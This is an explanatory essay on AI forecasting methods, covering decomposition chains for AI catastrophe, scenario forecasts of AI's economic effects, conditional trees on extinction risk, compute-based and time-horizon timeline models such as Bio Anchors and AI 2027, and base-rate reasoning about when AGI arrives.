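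Whether a chain leads to disaster or to safety matters at least as much as how many steps it has. Hickman reports the forecaster Eli Lifland's objection that Carlsmith's chain makes every step necessary for disaster, so blocking any one of them keeps people safe. A forecaster could equally list the steps necessary for safety. If each chain has five steps at 80%, the chance of disaster is 33% with the first chain and 67% with the second. A forecaster who has built one chain should build the other before trusting either.

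### A sum over scenarios: AI and economic growth

A chain follows a single path. When several quite different futures could lead to the outcome, it is better to forecast the outcome in each future and weight the forecasts by how likely each future is.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents gave each scenario a probability and forecast US economic growth both overall and within each scenario. The 69 economists in the final sample gave these figures:

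| Scenario | Average probability | Median forecast of annual growth, 2025–2029 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.77 |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 1.23 |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 0.46 |
| Total | 100% | | 2.5% |

The total matches the economists' median overall forecast of 2.5%. The comparison is rough because it mixes averages with medians, but it suggests that the group was fairly consistent. Individuals can check their own forecasts the same way. An overall forecast that is higher or lower than all of the scenario forecasts must contain a mistake. The researchers looked for such inconsistencies and gave people a chance to revise their answers.

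They also used the scenarios to find out what economists disagree about. Cunningham had earlier concluded that arguments over AI's economic effects are mainly about how quickly AI will advance. If so, people who agreed on the scenario would mostly agree on economic growth.

To test this, Karger and colleagues split the variance of the forecasts, which measures how widely they spread around their average. Y is the outcome, S the scenario and F a forecaster picked at random. E means an average, Var a variance, and the vertical bar means "given":

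Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S, F)] + E[Var(E[Y | S, F] | S)] + E[Var(E[Y | S] | F)] + Var(E[E[Y | S] | F])

The terms appear in the same order in the table, with the economists' results.

| Source of the spread | Growth, 2030 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between forecasters about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
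| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between forecasters about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread is uncertainty that individual forecasters report themselves. Nearly all the disagreement between forecasters is about how AI will affect the economy once it reaches a given level, rather than whether it will reach that level.

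This contradicts Cunningham, but the reason is partly arithmetic. The middle half of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability between 6.7% and 20%. Because they expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, that difference in probability changes the overall forecast by about 0.13 points. Their forecasts of growth under rapid progress differed by much more, with the middle half spanning 1.6 points, from 2.9% to 4.5%. For people who think rapid progress would bring growth of 30% a year, a possibility some researchers have discussed, the same difference in probability would move the overall forecast by nearly four points, and the speed of AI progress would be the main thing to argue about. The finding about these economists may therefore not hold for the wider debate.

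The method also has some gaps. Respondents gave a full range of uncertainty only for the rapid scenario and for their overall forecast, so the researchers had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios. Disagreement about which of those two will happen therefore counts as disagreement about economics. This probably matters little for growth, because their median forecasts differ by only 0.6 points. Karger and colleagues also note that two people can both imagine "rapid" progress but have different machines in mind. They think this had a limited effect, because people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics.

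### A tree of early indicators

Scenarios help with a forecast for 2030, when people will be able to check the answer. For a forecast about 2100, it is often more useful to ask what should change the forecast before then. A conditional tree starts with a distant outcome, branches on earlier events, and gives an updated probability of the outcome at the end of each branch.

The probabilities on the branches, weighted by how likely each branch is, have to average to the starting figure. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and would raise it to 20% after a warning sign that has a 10% chance of appearing by 2030. If the sign doesn't appear, the forecast has to fall to about 3.3%, since 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 3.3% ≈ 5%. A forecaster who would raise the forecast if the sign appeared but leave it unchanged otherwise is being inconsistent.

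This also gives a way to choose which events to watch. In the example, the forecast has a 10% chance of moving by 15 points and a 90% chance of moving by 1.7 points, an average of 3 points. An event that would raise the forecast to 90% but has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening gives an average move of 0.17 points, even though it sounds far more important. Forecasters call this kind of quantity the value of information, and it is high only when an event is both reasonably likely and able to change people's minds.

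McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at FRI used this idea in *Conditional Trees* (2024) to look for better questions about AI risk. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three highly skilled forecasters. The distant outcome was human extinction by 2100, which they defined as the population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. They asked each person for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would considerably change that person's estimate of the extinction risk, then turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria.

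Eight forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if it did or didn't happen. Seven were official superforecasters, and the eighth had a comparable record. McCaslin and colleagues measured the value of information by how far each forecaster expected to update, taking into account how likely the event was, and expressed it as a percentage of the maximum possible. They compared 13 of the new questions with the 10 AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms.

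Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference about one time in 40). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Nine of the 13 new questions scored higher than every platform question. The highest score, 6.34%, went to a question about AI causing large-scale deaths, followed by an ineffectual response. The best platform question, about success in aligning superhuman AI, scored 0.28%. Another high-scoring new question asks whether AI systems will restrict people's lives on a large scale by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year.

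Nine times is a large effect, but it rests on what eight people said they would believe later. It is hard to estimate how a rare event would change an already small probability, and the forecasters made some of these estimates very quickly. The comparison is also a little unfair to the platforms, because people may choose a question because it interests them, not because of what it implies about extinction. The study shows that asking experts what would change their minds can produce questions that forecasters find more informative, but nobody can check yet whether the trees make forecasts of extinction more accurate. The first real test comes after 2030, when researchers can see whether people update as they said they would.

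### Does decomposition improve accuracy?

The most relevant experiments are about estimating quantities. In *Judgmental Decomposition: When Does It Work?* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994), people estimated quantities either directly or by estimating the parts and multiplying them. Decomposition improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very uncertain about it. For other quantities, it often made the estimates worse.

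Decomposition replaces one guess with several, each with its own error, so it helps when people know the parts much better than the whole. Someone who can't directly estimate how much electricity AI will use in 2030 may still know something about the number of chips and the power each one draws. But someone who already has a good recent figure for the whole may only add error by rebuilding it from parts.

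The experiments provide less evidence about chains of probabilities. In their favour, Kaufman says businesses often estimate what share of people will end up buying something by multiplying the share who get through each step, and that this works much better than guessing the overall share. These businesses usually have data for every step and soon learn how wrong their estimates were, but nobody has data on how often AI systems that cause a trillion dollars of damage go on to disempower humanity. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post adds that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time. This shows that forecasters can use the method and be accurate, but they might have done as well without it.

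Hickman describes a forecast that decomposition clearly hurt. In September 2022 the question was whether Xi Jinping would still be general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year. Hickman listed ways he might lose the post, such as dying, retiring, being deposed or taking a different title, gave each a small probability and calculated the chance that none would happen. The result was 72%, compared with the crowd's forecast of 94%. Xi kept the post, so Hickman's Brier score was 0.078 and the crowd's would have been 0.004.

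The mistake is the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy, and the forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* discusses the general problem. Listing many alternative routes to an outcome raises its estimated probability, just as listing many necessary steps lowers it. If a forecaster lists thirty ways to lose a job and gives each a 1% chance, the chance of keeping it falls to 74%. It is easy to think of more ways, and very hard to tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. Hickman had also treated the events as independent, although Xi couldn't both retire and be deposed.

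One remedy is to decompose the same question in more than one way. Hickman did this for AI catastrophe and got 16.1% with Carlsmith's chain but 1.7% with a chain by another forecaster, Jonathan Mann. Mann's chain multiplies the probabilities that AI will have the motive (30.4%), the means (10%) and the opportunity (60%) to cause doom, and that the same AI or group of AIs will have all three (95%). Hickman's two estimates differ more than ninefold, even though they are for roughly the same question.

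Hickman suggests averaging such results, giving more weight to the models that make more sense, and then checking the answer against intuition. The method of averaging also matters, since the ordinary average here is 8.9% and the geometric mean is about 5%. A forecaster who used only one of the chains would not have seen how much the answer depended on that choice.

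## Models that forecast AI timelines from their drivers

Some forecasters predict when powerful AI will arrive by breaking AI progress down into its drivers, such as money, chips and better algorithms. They estimate how fast each is growing and calculate when AI will reach some threshold. Because growth compounds, an error in one rate can move the date by a decade.

Two especially well-known models are Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report and the timelines forecast that the AI Futures Project published alongside *AI 2027* in April 2025.

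### Biological anchors

Cotra tried to forecast when developers would build transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as big an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her method compares the computation needed to train such a system with the computation developers can afford. She measures computation in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs.

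Nobody knew how many FLOP transformative AI would need, so Cotra based several guesses on biology. Some started from the computing power of the human brain and differed in whether the AI would have to learn to plan over seconds, weeks or years. Another was the total number of calculations done by animals' brains over evolution. She gave these "anchors" different weights and combined them into a probability distribution.

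The supply side is a product:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how far each FLOP goes. If researchers halve the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, it doubles. The forecast for year t is then:

P(transformative AI by year t) = P(FLOP required ≤ effective compute in year t)

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the Bio Anchors median as about 2050, while Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives it as 2053. Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022.

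Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model set the requirement in the same way but added a feedback loop. He divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute AI needs to go from automating 20% of them to all of them. As AI takes over tasks, research speeds up, although each improvement takes more effort than the last. This moved the median earlier, to 2040 or 2043, again depending on who reports it.

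### Which input was wrong

In 2025 John Crox published a report card on Davidson's model, using Epoch AI's data on what had happened since 2020. Most of his findings apply to Cotra's model too. Alexander gives the yearly growth rates:

| Input | Assumed growth per year | Observed growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used for training | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
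| Effective compute (the product) | 3.6× | 10.7× |

(The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3.) Cotra and Davidson got spending and hardware prices nearly right, but they left out the growth that came from longer training runs. Algorithmic efficiency accounts for about three-quarters of the total error, measured on a logarithmic scale so that multiplied errors add up.

The model falls behind by a factor of three after one year, about 230 after five, and over 50,000 after ten.

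A simplified version shows how this affects the forecast date. Suppose transformative AI needs a trillion times GPT-3's effective compute, roughly the gap Alexander describes, and that effective compute grows at a constant rate from 2020.

| Growth rates used | Effective compute per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both as assumed | 3.6× | 22 | 2042 |
| Only computation corrected | 4.7× | 18 | 2038 |
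| Only algorithmic efficiency corrected | 8.3× | 13 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7× | 12 | 2032 |

These dates differ from the published medians because the real models use a range of requirements and more complicated growth, but the pattern is the same. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's full model, the date moved to 2030.

The anchors have little effect on the forecast, although they do look strange and had drawn most of the criticism. At the assumed growth rate, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by less than two years. Alexander adds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

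Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her principal source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. They found that the computation needed to match the 2012 model had halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency grew 1.7× a year. Cotra assumed slower growth of 1.3× a year, which implies a halving time of about 32 months. She reasoned that researchers can directly optimise a narrow benchmark but can't do that for a transformative system nobody has built.

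Her adjustment was reasonable but went in the wrong direction. Still, it accounts for only about a third of the error in this input, because even the paper's own rate was far too low for frontier AI. According to Alexander, researchers had already found most of the easy savings on an old image-recognition task, while frontier models still had plenty of room for improvement. Epoch AI attributes the threefold yearly gain to new training techniques and better data.

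The model was also overconfident, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out that Cotra put a wide distribution on the requirement but used single values for important growth rates, which probably caused the overconfidence. The blogger Nostalgebraist had also noticed that the algorithmic forecast depended on one paper about image classifiers, although his main complaint was about hardware.

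Yudkowsky made the more basic objection that a new approach to AI would make the calculation irrelevant. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones sooner. Alexander concludes that no such shift has happened, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote in March that her January forecasts for software engineering also felt much too conservative already.

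### The AI 2027 timelines model

By 2025 forecasters could measure AI's progress on real tasks, so they no longer had to set the threshold by comparing AI with a brain. The *AI 2027* forecast estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI as productive as the company would be with 30 times as many programmers, each as good as its best one and 30 times faster. Daniel Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median had already moved to 2028, according to *Introducing AI 2027*.

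The simpler of the two methods in AI 2027's timelines model extends METR's time-horizon trend. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) reconstructs its equations from the code. The simulation starts with a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It runs until the horizon reaches the length each forecaster thinks a superhuman coder needs, which was 1.5 months of human work for Nikola Jurkovic and 10 years for Eli Lifland. It then adds a few months for the system to become cheap and fast enough.

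The forecasters gave about 40% probability to ordinary exponential growth and another 40% to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The two equations are:

exponential: H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T₀)

superexponential: H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ the first doubling time, t the time since the start and α the reduction per doubling, here 0.1. Counting a working year as 2,000 hours, the curves reach the thresholds after this many months:

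| Threshold | Doublings needed | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's. This delays the superhuman coder by 28 months on the exponential curve but by only 8 months on the superexponential curve. Doubling times on that curve shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the curve reaches infinity around the start of 2029 and the equation stops making sense after that.

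The forecasters gave several reasons for expecting faster doublings. Going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks. The doubling time in METR's trend was also shorter in 2024–2025, at about 3.5 months, compared with 7 months since 2019. And an AI that beats people at tasks of every length should arguably have an unlimited horizon.

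On top of either curve, the model adds a speed-up from AI helping with AI research. Even the "exponential" version therefore bends upwards.

### titotal's critique and the reply

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, objected first to the choice of curve. Many curves grow faster than exponentially, and METR had measured only 11 models. He fitted two three-parameter curves to those points and found almost no difference in how well they fitted. One reaches an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reaches a few months. He then drew six curves, each with a plausible story, and got dates for a superhuman coder ranging from mid-2026 to 2035, plus one curve that never gets there.

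He also found the stated reasons weak. A beginner with tutorials might manage a week-long job, but a year-long job takes experience, and an AI has fewer examples of such jobs to learn from. The recent acceleration could be a one-off gain from training models to act as agents. The forecasters themselves doubted that time horizons, as METR defines them, would ever become infinite.

The forecast's most likely date for a superhuman coder comes from the assumed curve and barely depends on what AI can do today. When a Reddit user replaced the starting horizon of 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, that date was still mid-2026. On the superexponential curve alone, starting 60 billion times lower delays Jurkovic's date by only about 15 months. The simulation's median did move, to 2035, because the lower start adds more than 13 years on exponential runs.

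The model also fit past data poorly. titotal applied its research speed-up to earlier years and found that it implied AI progress was about two-thirds faster in early 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30%. With the speed-up included, the median superexponential curve didn't match METR's historical data. The project had widely shared a chart that seemed to fit the data better, but the model hadn't produced it.

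The forecasters preferred the second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It estimates when AI will reach top human scores on RE-Bench, extends the time horizon from there to about half a month of work, and adds time for the differences between benchmarks and real jobs, such as larger and messier software projects. titotal put the central estimates at about 18 months for the time-horizon step and 24.5 months for the gaps. Nobody could check the gap estimates against data, because they concerned systems that didn't exist. The forecasters also chose the RE-Bench date by judgment instead of taking it directly from the curve shown in the write-up.

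Replying for himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland conceded several mistakes, agreed that the shared chart was unrepresentative, withdrew one argument for the superexponential curve and awarded titotal $500. He still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility and the model, "unfortunately", the best available. He also defended estimating important factors without good data, arguing that a model limited to well-measured trends would have to leave them out.

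That defence has some merit, because leaving out AI's help with research amounts to assuming that it has no effect, which is also a guess. But the defence doesn't justify this particular curve, or giving it 40%. The critique shows that the model's dates were mostly its makers' judgments in mathematical form, but not that those judgments were wrong.

### The December 2025 model

Lifland had moved his median for the preferred method to 2030 by the time titotal published. In December the AI Futures Project replaced the whole model. The new one still uses the time-horizon trend, but only to estimate how much effective compute full automation of coding requires. It then simulates computing power, staff and research progress to find when a company will have that much effective compute. Later stages cover automating "research taste" (the skill of choosing good experiments) and then AI improving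 itself.

With Lifland's central estimates, the old time-horizon method gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder if growth was superexponential. The new model gives December 2031. The project divided the five-year delay like this:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps research less before it can automate coding | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
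| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Including the computing power needed for experiments | 1 year |

The largest change concerns the research speed-up, which titotal had singled out. The old model's makers had unknowingly assumed that software progress never got harder. A bug had also exaggerated how much early AI systems would help, so the first forecast date was partly the result of a programming error. The project says that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence about AI did.

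### Changing one growth rate

The December release included a sensitivity test. Kokotajlo's version forecast 2029 for an "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Changing his superexponential trend alone to an exponential one moved the date to 2034. With the exponential trend and a doubling time of about 4 months, the date was 2030.

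His usual doubling time had been 5.5 months, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Changing this one input by a month and a half therefore moved the forecast by about four years. In April 2026 the forecasters adopted shorter doubling times, 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

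In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set the threshold. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. They also published a simplified uplift model that anyone can check with a calculator:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

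Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 now, 20 at the threshold, and a doubling time of 5 months. That requires log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Input changed | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 7 months | 30 | February 2029 |
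| Uplift needed 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift now 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |

Each extra month of doubling time delays the date by about four months. The last two rows change the date even more, and they reflect real uncertainty about today's uplift. An uplift of 4 is the average that Anthropic's employees reported in a survey, while 1.04 is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, from a METR study that METR thought had underestimated the effect. A better measurement of today's uplift would therefore improve this forecast more than a better theory of the threshold.

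The three ways of setting the threshold all gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project said made it somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledged that they may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

### The surprise of November 2026

Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of the August model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

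In response, they moved their dates much earlier. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher", able to replace all of a company's human researchers, would arrive before 2029. In November all the forecasters expected one in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027.

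That last figure is less reliable than the others. If a model gave an event less than a 4% chance, the event occurs only in simulations with unusual inputs, and the model may have been wrong about more than those inputs. METR's estimate is also uncertain, since METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall rate between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one.

Other writers accepted the evidence but only part of the update. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and noted that small differences in acceleration can change the dates dramatically. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected to Lifland and colleagues' further forecast of a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli pointed out that METR had studied only the automation of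 AI research, and that progress in other fields may depend on data that AI researchers can't easily collect.

The link between benchmarks and real work is also in doubt. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with the length of tasks that AI completes inside companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed constant and horizons doubled every four months, real work would lag by only about 20 months. But Naam reports that the gap is growing, which would lengthen the lag.

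### Using a model without trusting its date

An explicit model is easier to correct than a researcher's hunch that AGI is 30 years away. Davidson had written down every step behind a forecast for the 2040s, so Crox could replace two of the growth rates and see the date move to 2030.

Forecasters can also use a model to find where more research would be useful, if they vary its inputs before publishing. In the simplified version of Cotra's model, using the image-recognition paper's growth rate without her adjustment moves the date from 2042 to 2038, while a tenfold change in the requirement moves it by less than two years. That comparison was possible in 2020 and would have been a good reason to spend more time on algorithms and less on animal brains.

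Models are also suited to conditional forecasts. METR's trend line can't show what happens if companies run short of chips or electricity, because calendar time is its only input. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the time horizon as depending on computing power and algorithms, with algorithmic progress depending on the computing power available for experiments. The model can therefore estimate how much slower growth in computing power would delay a given horizon, assuming that AI can't set off runaway improvement through better software alone.

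Forecasters need to spread the model's output over a wider range of dates before using it as an actual probability. Brendan Halstead's version of the August model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%.

It is less clear whether to move the median earlier or later. Cotra adjusted for slower algorithmic progress, which made her forecast less accurate. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for an automated coder from the model's late 2030 to 2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes, but evidence from 2026 has pointed toward an earlier date. Unknown mistakes can make a date too late as easily as too early, so they are a better reason to widen the range in both directions than to move the median later.

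## Choosing a base rate

A base rate needs only a count of similar past cases, not the estimates of spending, chips and algorithms that a model of AI's drivers needs. The count is easy to turn into a probability. Deciding which cases to count is the hard part, and for AI that choice can change the probability tenfold.

### Reference class forecasting

In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman put together a team to write a textbook on decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that he then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how long similar teams had needed from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He had known this but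 still gave an estimate close to everyone else's. The team finished the book eight years later.

Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's second answer "surely a fluke", so the story illustrates the method without proving that it works. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, he and Lovallo put the underlying mistake down to a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out a procedure for avoiding it, called reference class forecasting:

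1. Find a class of similar past projects.
2. Work out the distribution of their outcomes.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

Flyvbjerg wants a reference class broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison, and these aims conflict. If an event happened in 40% of past cases, the margin of error from chance alone (one standard error) is about 15 percentage points with ten cases and 5 points with a hundred. But a forecaster who expands a class from ten cases to a hundred will usually include some that have little in common with the case being forecast.

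The best evidence for the method comes from construction. Flyvbjerg found that rail projects cost 44.7% more than forecast on average, and that forecasts had not improved in 70 years. In 2004 the British government adopted his method for large transport projects. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, reports that the average British overrun then fell from 38% to 5%. Part of that drop comes from the method itself, which adds past overruns to new budgets. A £138 million project is 38% over a £100 million budget but only 5% over a £131 million one. The forecasts improved, but the projects may not have become cheaper. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared the method with the most common ways of forecasting projects on real project data and found that it performed best for both cost and time.

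Railways have plenty of precedents, though. Flyvbjerg accepts that a good reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies and that the outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than anything in the record. Forecasts about AI often have both problems.

### Turning a count into a probability

When a class contains some successes, the forecaster divides them by the total time the cases were open to get a yearly rate, r. If the rate stays constant, the chance of at least one success in the next m years is:

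P = 1 − (1 − r)^m

A 10% chance each year becomes a 65% chance over ten years, not 100%. When several cases are open, m is the total number of case-years, so six problems open for five years give m = 30.

This doesn't work for AGI, because zero successes divided by any number of years is zero. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with a similar difficulty in his sunrise problem, which asks how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all anyone knows is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each trial has the same unknown chance of success and that, before any trials, every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The result is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2), and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is:

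P = m/(n + m + 1)

The Dartmouth workshop launched AI as a field in 1956, so by 2026 there had been 70 years without AGI. On that count, the chance of AGI within the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

The start date matters a lot. Counting from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, gives 10/37, or 27%. Counting from the first digital computer in 1945 gives 11%. The length of a trial hardly matters by now, since using months instead of years gives 12.5%.

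Laplace's rule looks much worse when applied to the beginning of the field. It implies that the scientists at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. If they had counted in months, the ten-year figure would have been 99%. The rule leaves out the fact that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

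Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to include that knowledge. He asked what probability of AGI by 2036 someone should give if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and since heard only how much time, labour and computing power went into AI each year, and that nobody had yet built AGI. He defined AGI as AI that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

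His main change was to the first-trial probability, the chance that the first year of work succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at one in two. If it is instead one in N, and the forecaster keeps the single imaginary success, the formula becomes:

P = m/(N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson preferred N = 300. With 64 failed years by 2020 and 16 to go, that gives 16/379, or 4.2%, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule. (Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives his first-trial probability as 4%, but 4% is his calendar-year estimate for AGI by 2036.)

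Davidson got the 1 in 300 from four reference classes, which give quite different numbers. The last column shows the result of the formula above for each class.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, as of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tries to build | Above 1 in 3,000; cautiously 1 in 300; optimistically 1 in 50 | Above 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% |
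| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 8.9% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Below 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | 6.4% |

He considered the ambitious technologies most relevant. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, then lowered his estimate because the list left out fields that had failed. The conjectures had the best data but seemed to him the least like AGI. He called all four arguments fairly weak and said a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

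The reference class problem is that any event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and no formula identifies the right one. AGI is a hard research goal, a possible industrial revolution and a piece of software, and each description suggests different cases to count.

Davidson also varied the other inputs. Starting from his 4.2%, the main changes have these effects:

| Choice changed | AGI by 2036 |
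|---|---|
| None | 4.2% |
| First-trial probability 1 in 100 | 8.9% |
| First-trial probability 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |
| Half an imaginary success instead of one | 3.6% |
| Count from 2000 | 4.8% |
| Count from 1650 | 2.3% |
| Trials measured in research labour | 8% |
| Trials measured in computing power | 15% |

The start date matters much less than it did under Laplace's rule, because someone who always expected AGI to be hard learns little from a few extra decades of failure.

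The choice of what counts as a trial matters more. In the labour version, a trial is a 1% increase in all the research time ever spent on AI. Davidson estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so each calendar year contained unusually many trials. In the computing version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system. This computation was growing even faster, which helped raise the estimate to 15%, although part of the rise comes from giving half the weight to a late start date. Davidson's overall estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. It also allowed a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible.

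Davidson estimates the first-trial probability of AGI by asking how likely a field like AI research is to succeed within 50 or 100 years and working backwards. People can have reasonable opinions about that. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called his framework useless because AGI has no clear first trial and so no sensible first-trial probability. That seems too harsh, because Davidson never uses a literal first year.

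A more serious weakness is that the calendar-year version takes no account of AI progress when it is updated. By 2026 there had been 70 failures, with ten years left until 2036, so it gives 10/379, or 2.6%. Between 2020 and 2026 AI went from GPT-3 to proving famous conjectures, but this version counts those years only as six more failures. Davidson had listed this limitation himself. His framework deliberately leaves out how close AI is to the goal, which some forecasters consider the most important evidence.

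### Two base rates for the Millennium problems

The Millennium Prize Problems seem to be an easier case, since people have at least solved one. When FRI surveyed its panel in August and September 2025, six of the seven had been open for just over 25 years since the Clay Mathematics Institute announced the prizes. The Poincaré conjecture had lasted about two and a half. That makes about 154 problem-years and one solution. For the six remaining problems over five years:

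1 − (1 − 1/154)^30 = 18%

Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who found the two-year rule, objected to counting from 2000. He told the Forecasting Research Institute that the problems were about 100 years old on average, and that one solution in all that time was "not exactly rapid progress". Seven problems at 100 years each make about 700 problem-years:

1 − (1 − 1/700)^30 = 4%

The shorter count gives a better estimate of the yearly rate. The institute chose problems that were still unsolved in 2000, so none of them could have been solved before then. If somebody had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 1950, it wouldn't be on the list. The long history does show that the problems are hard, but counting the years before 2000 makes the rate too low.

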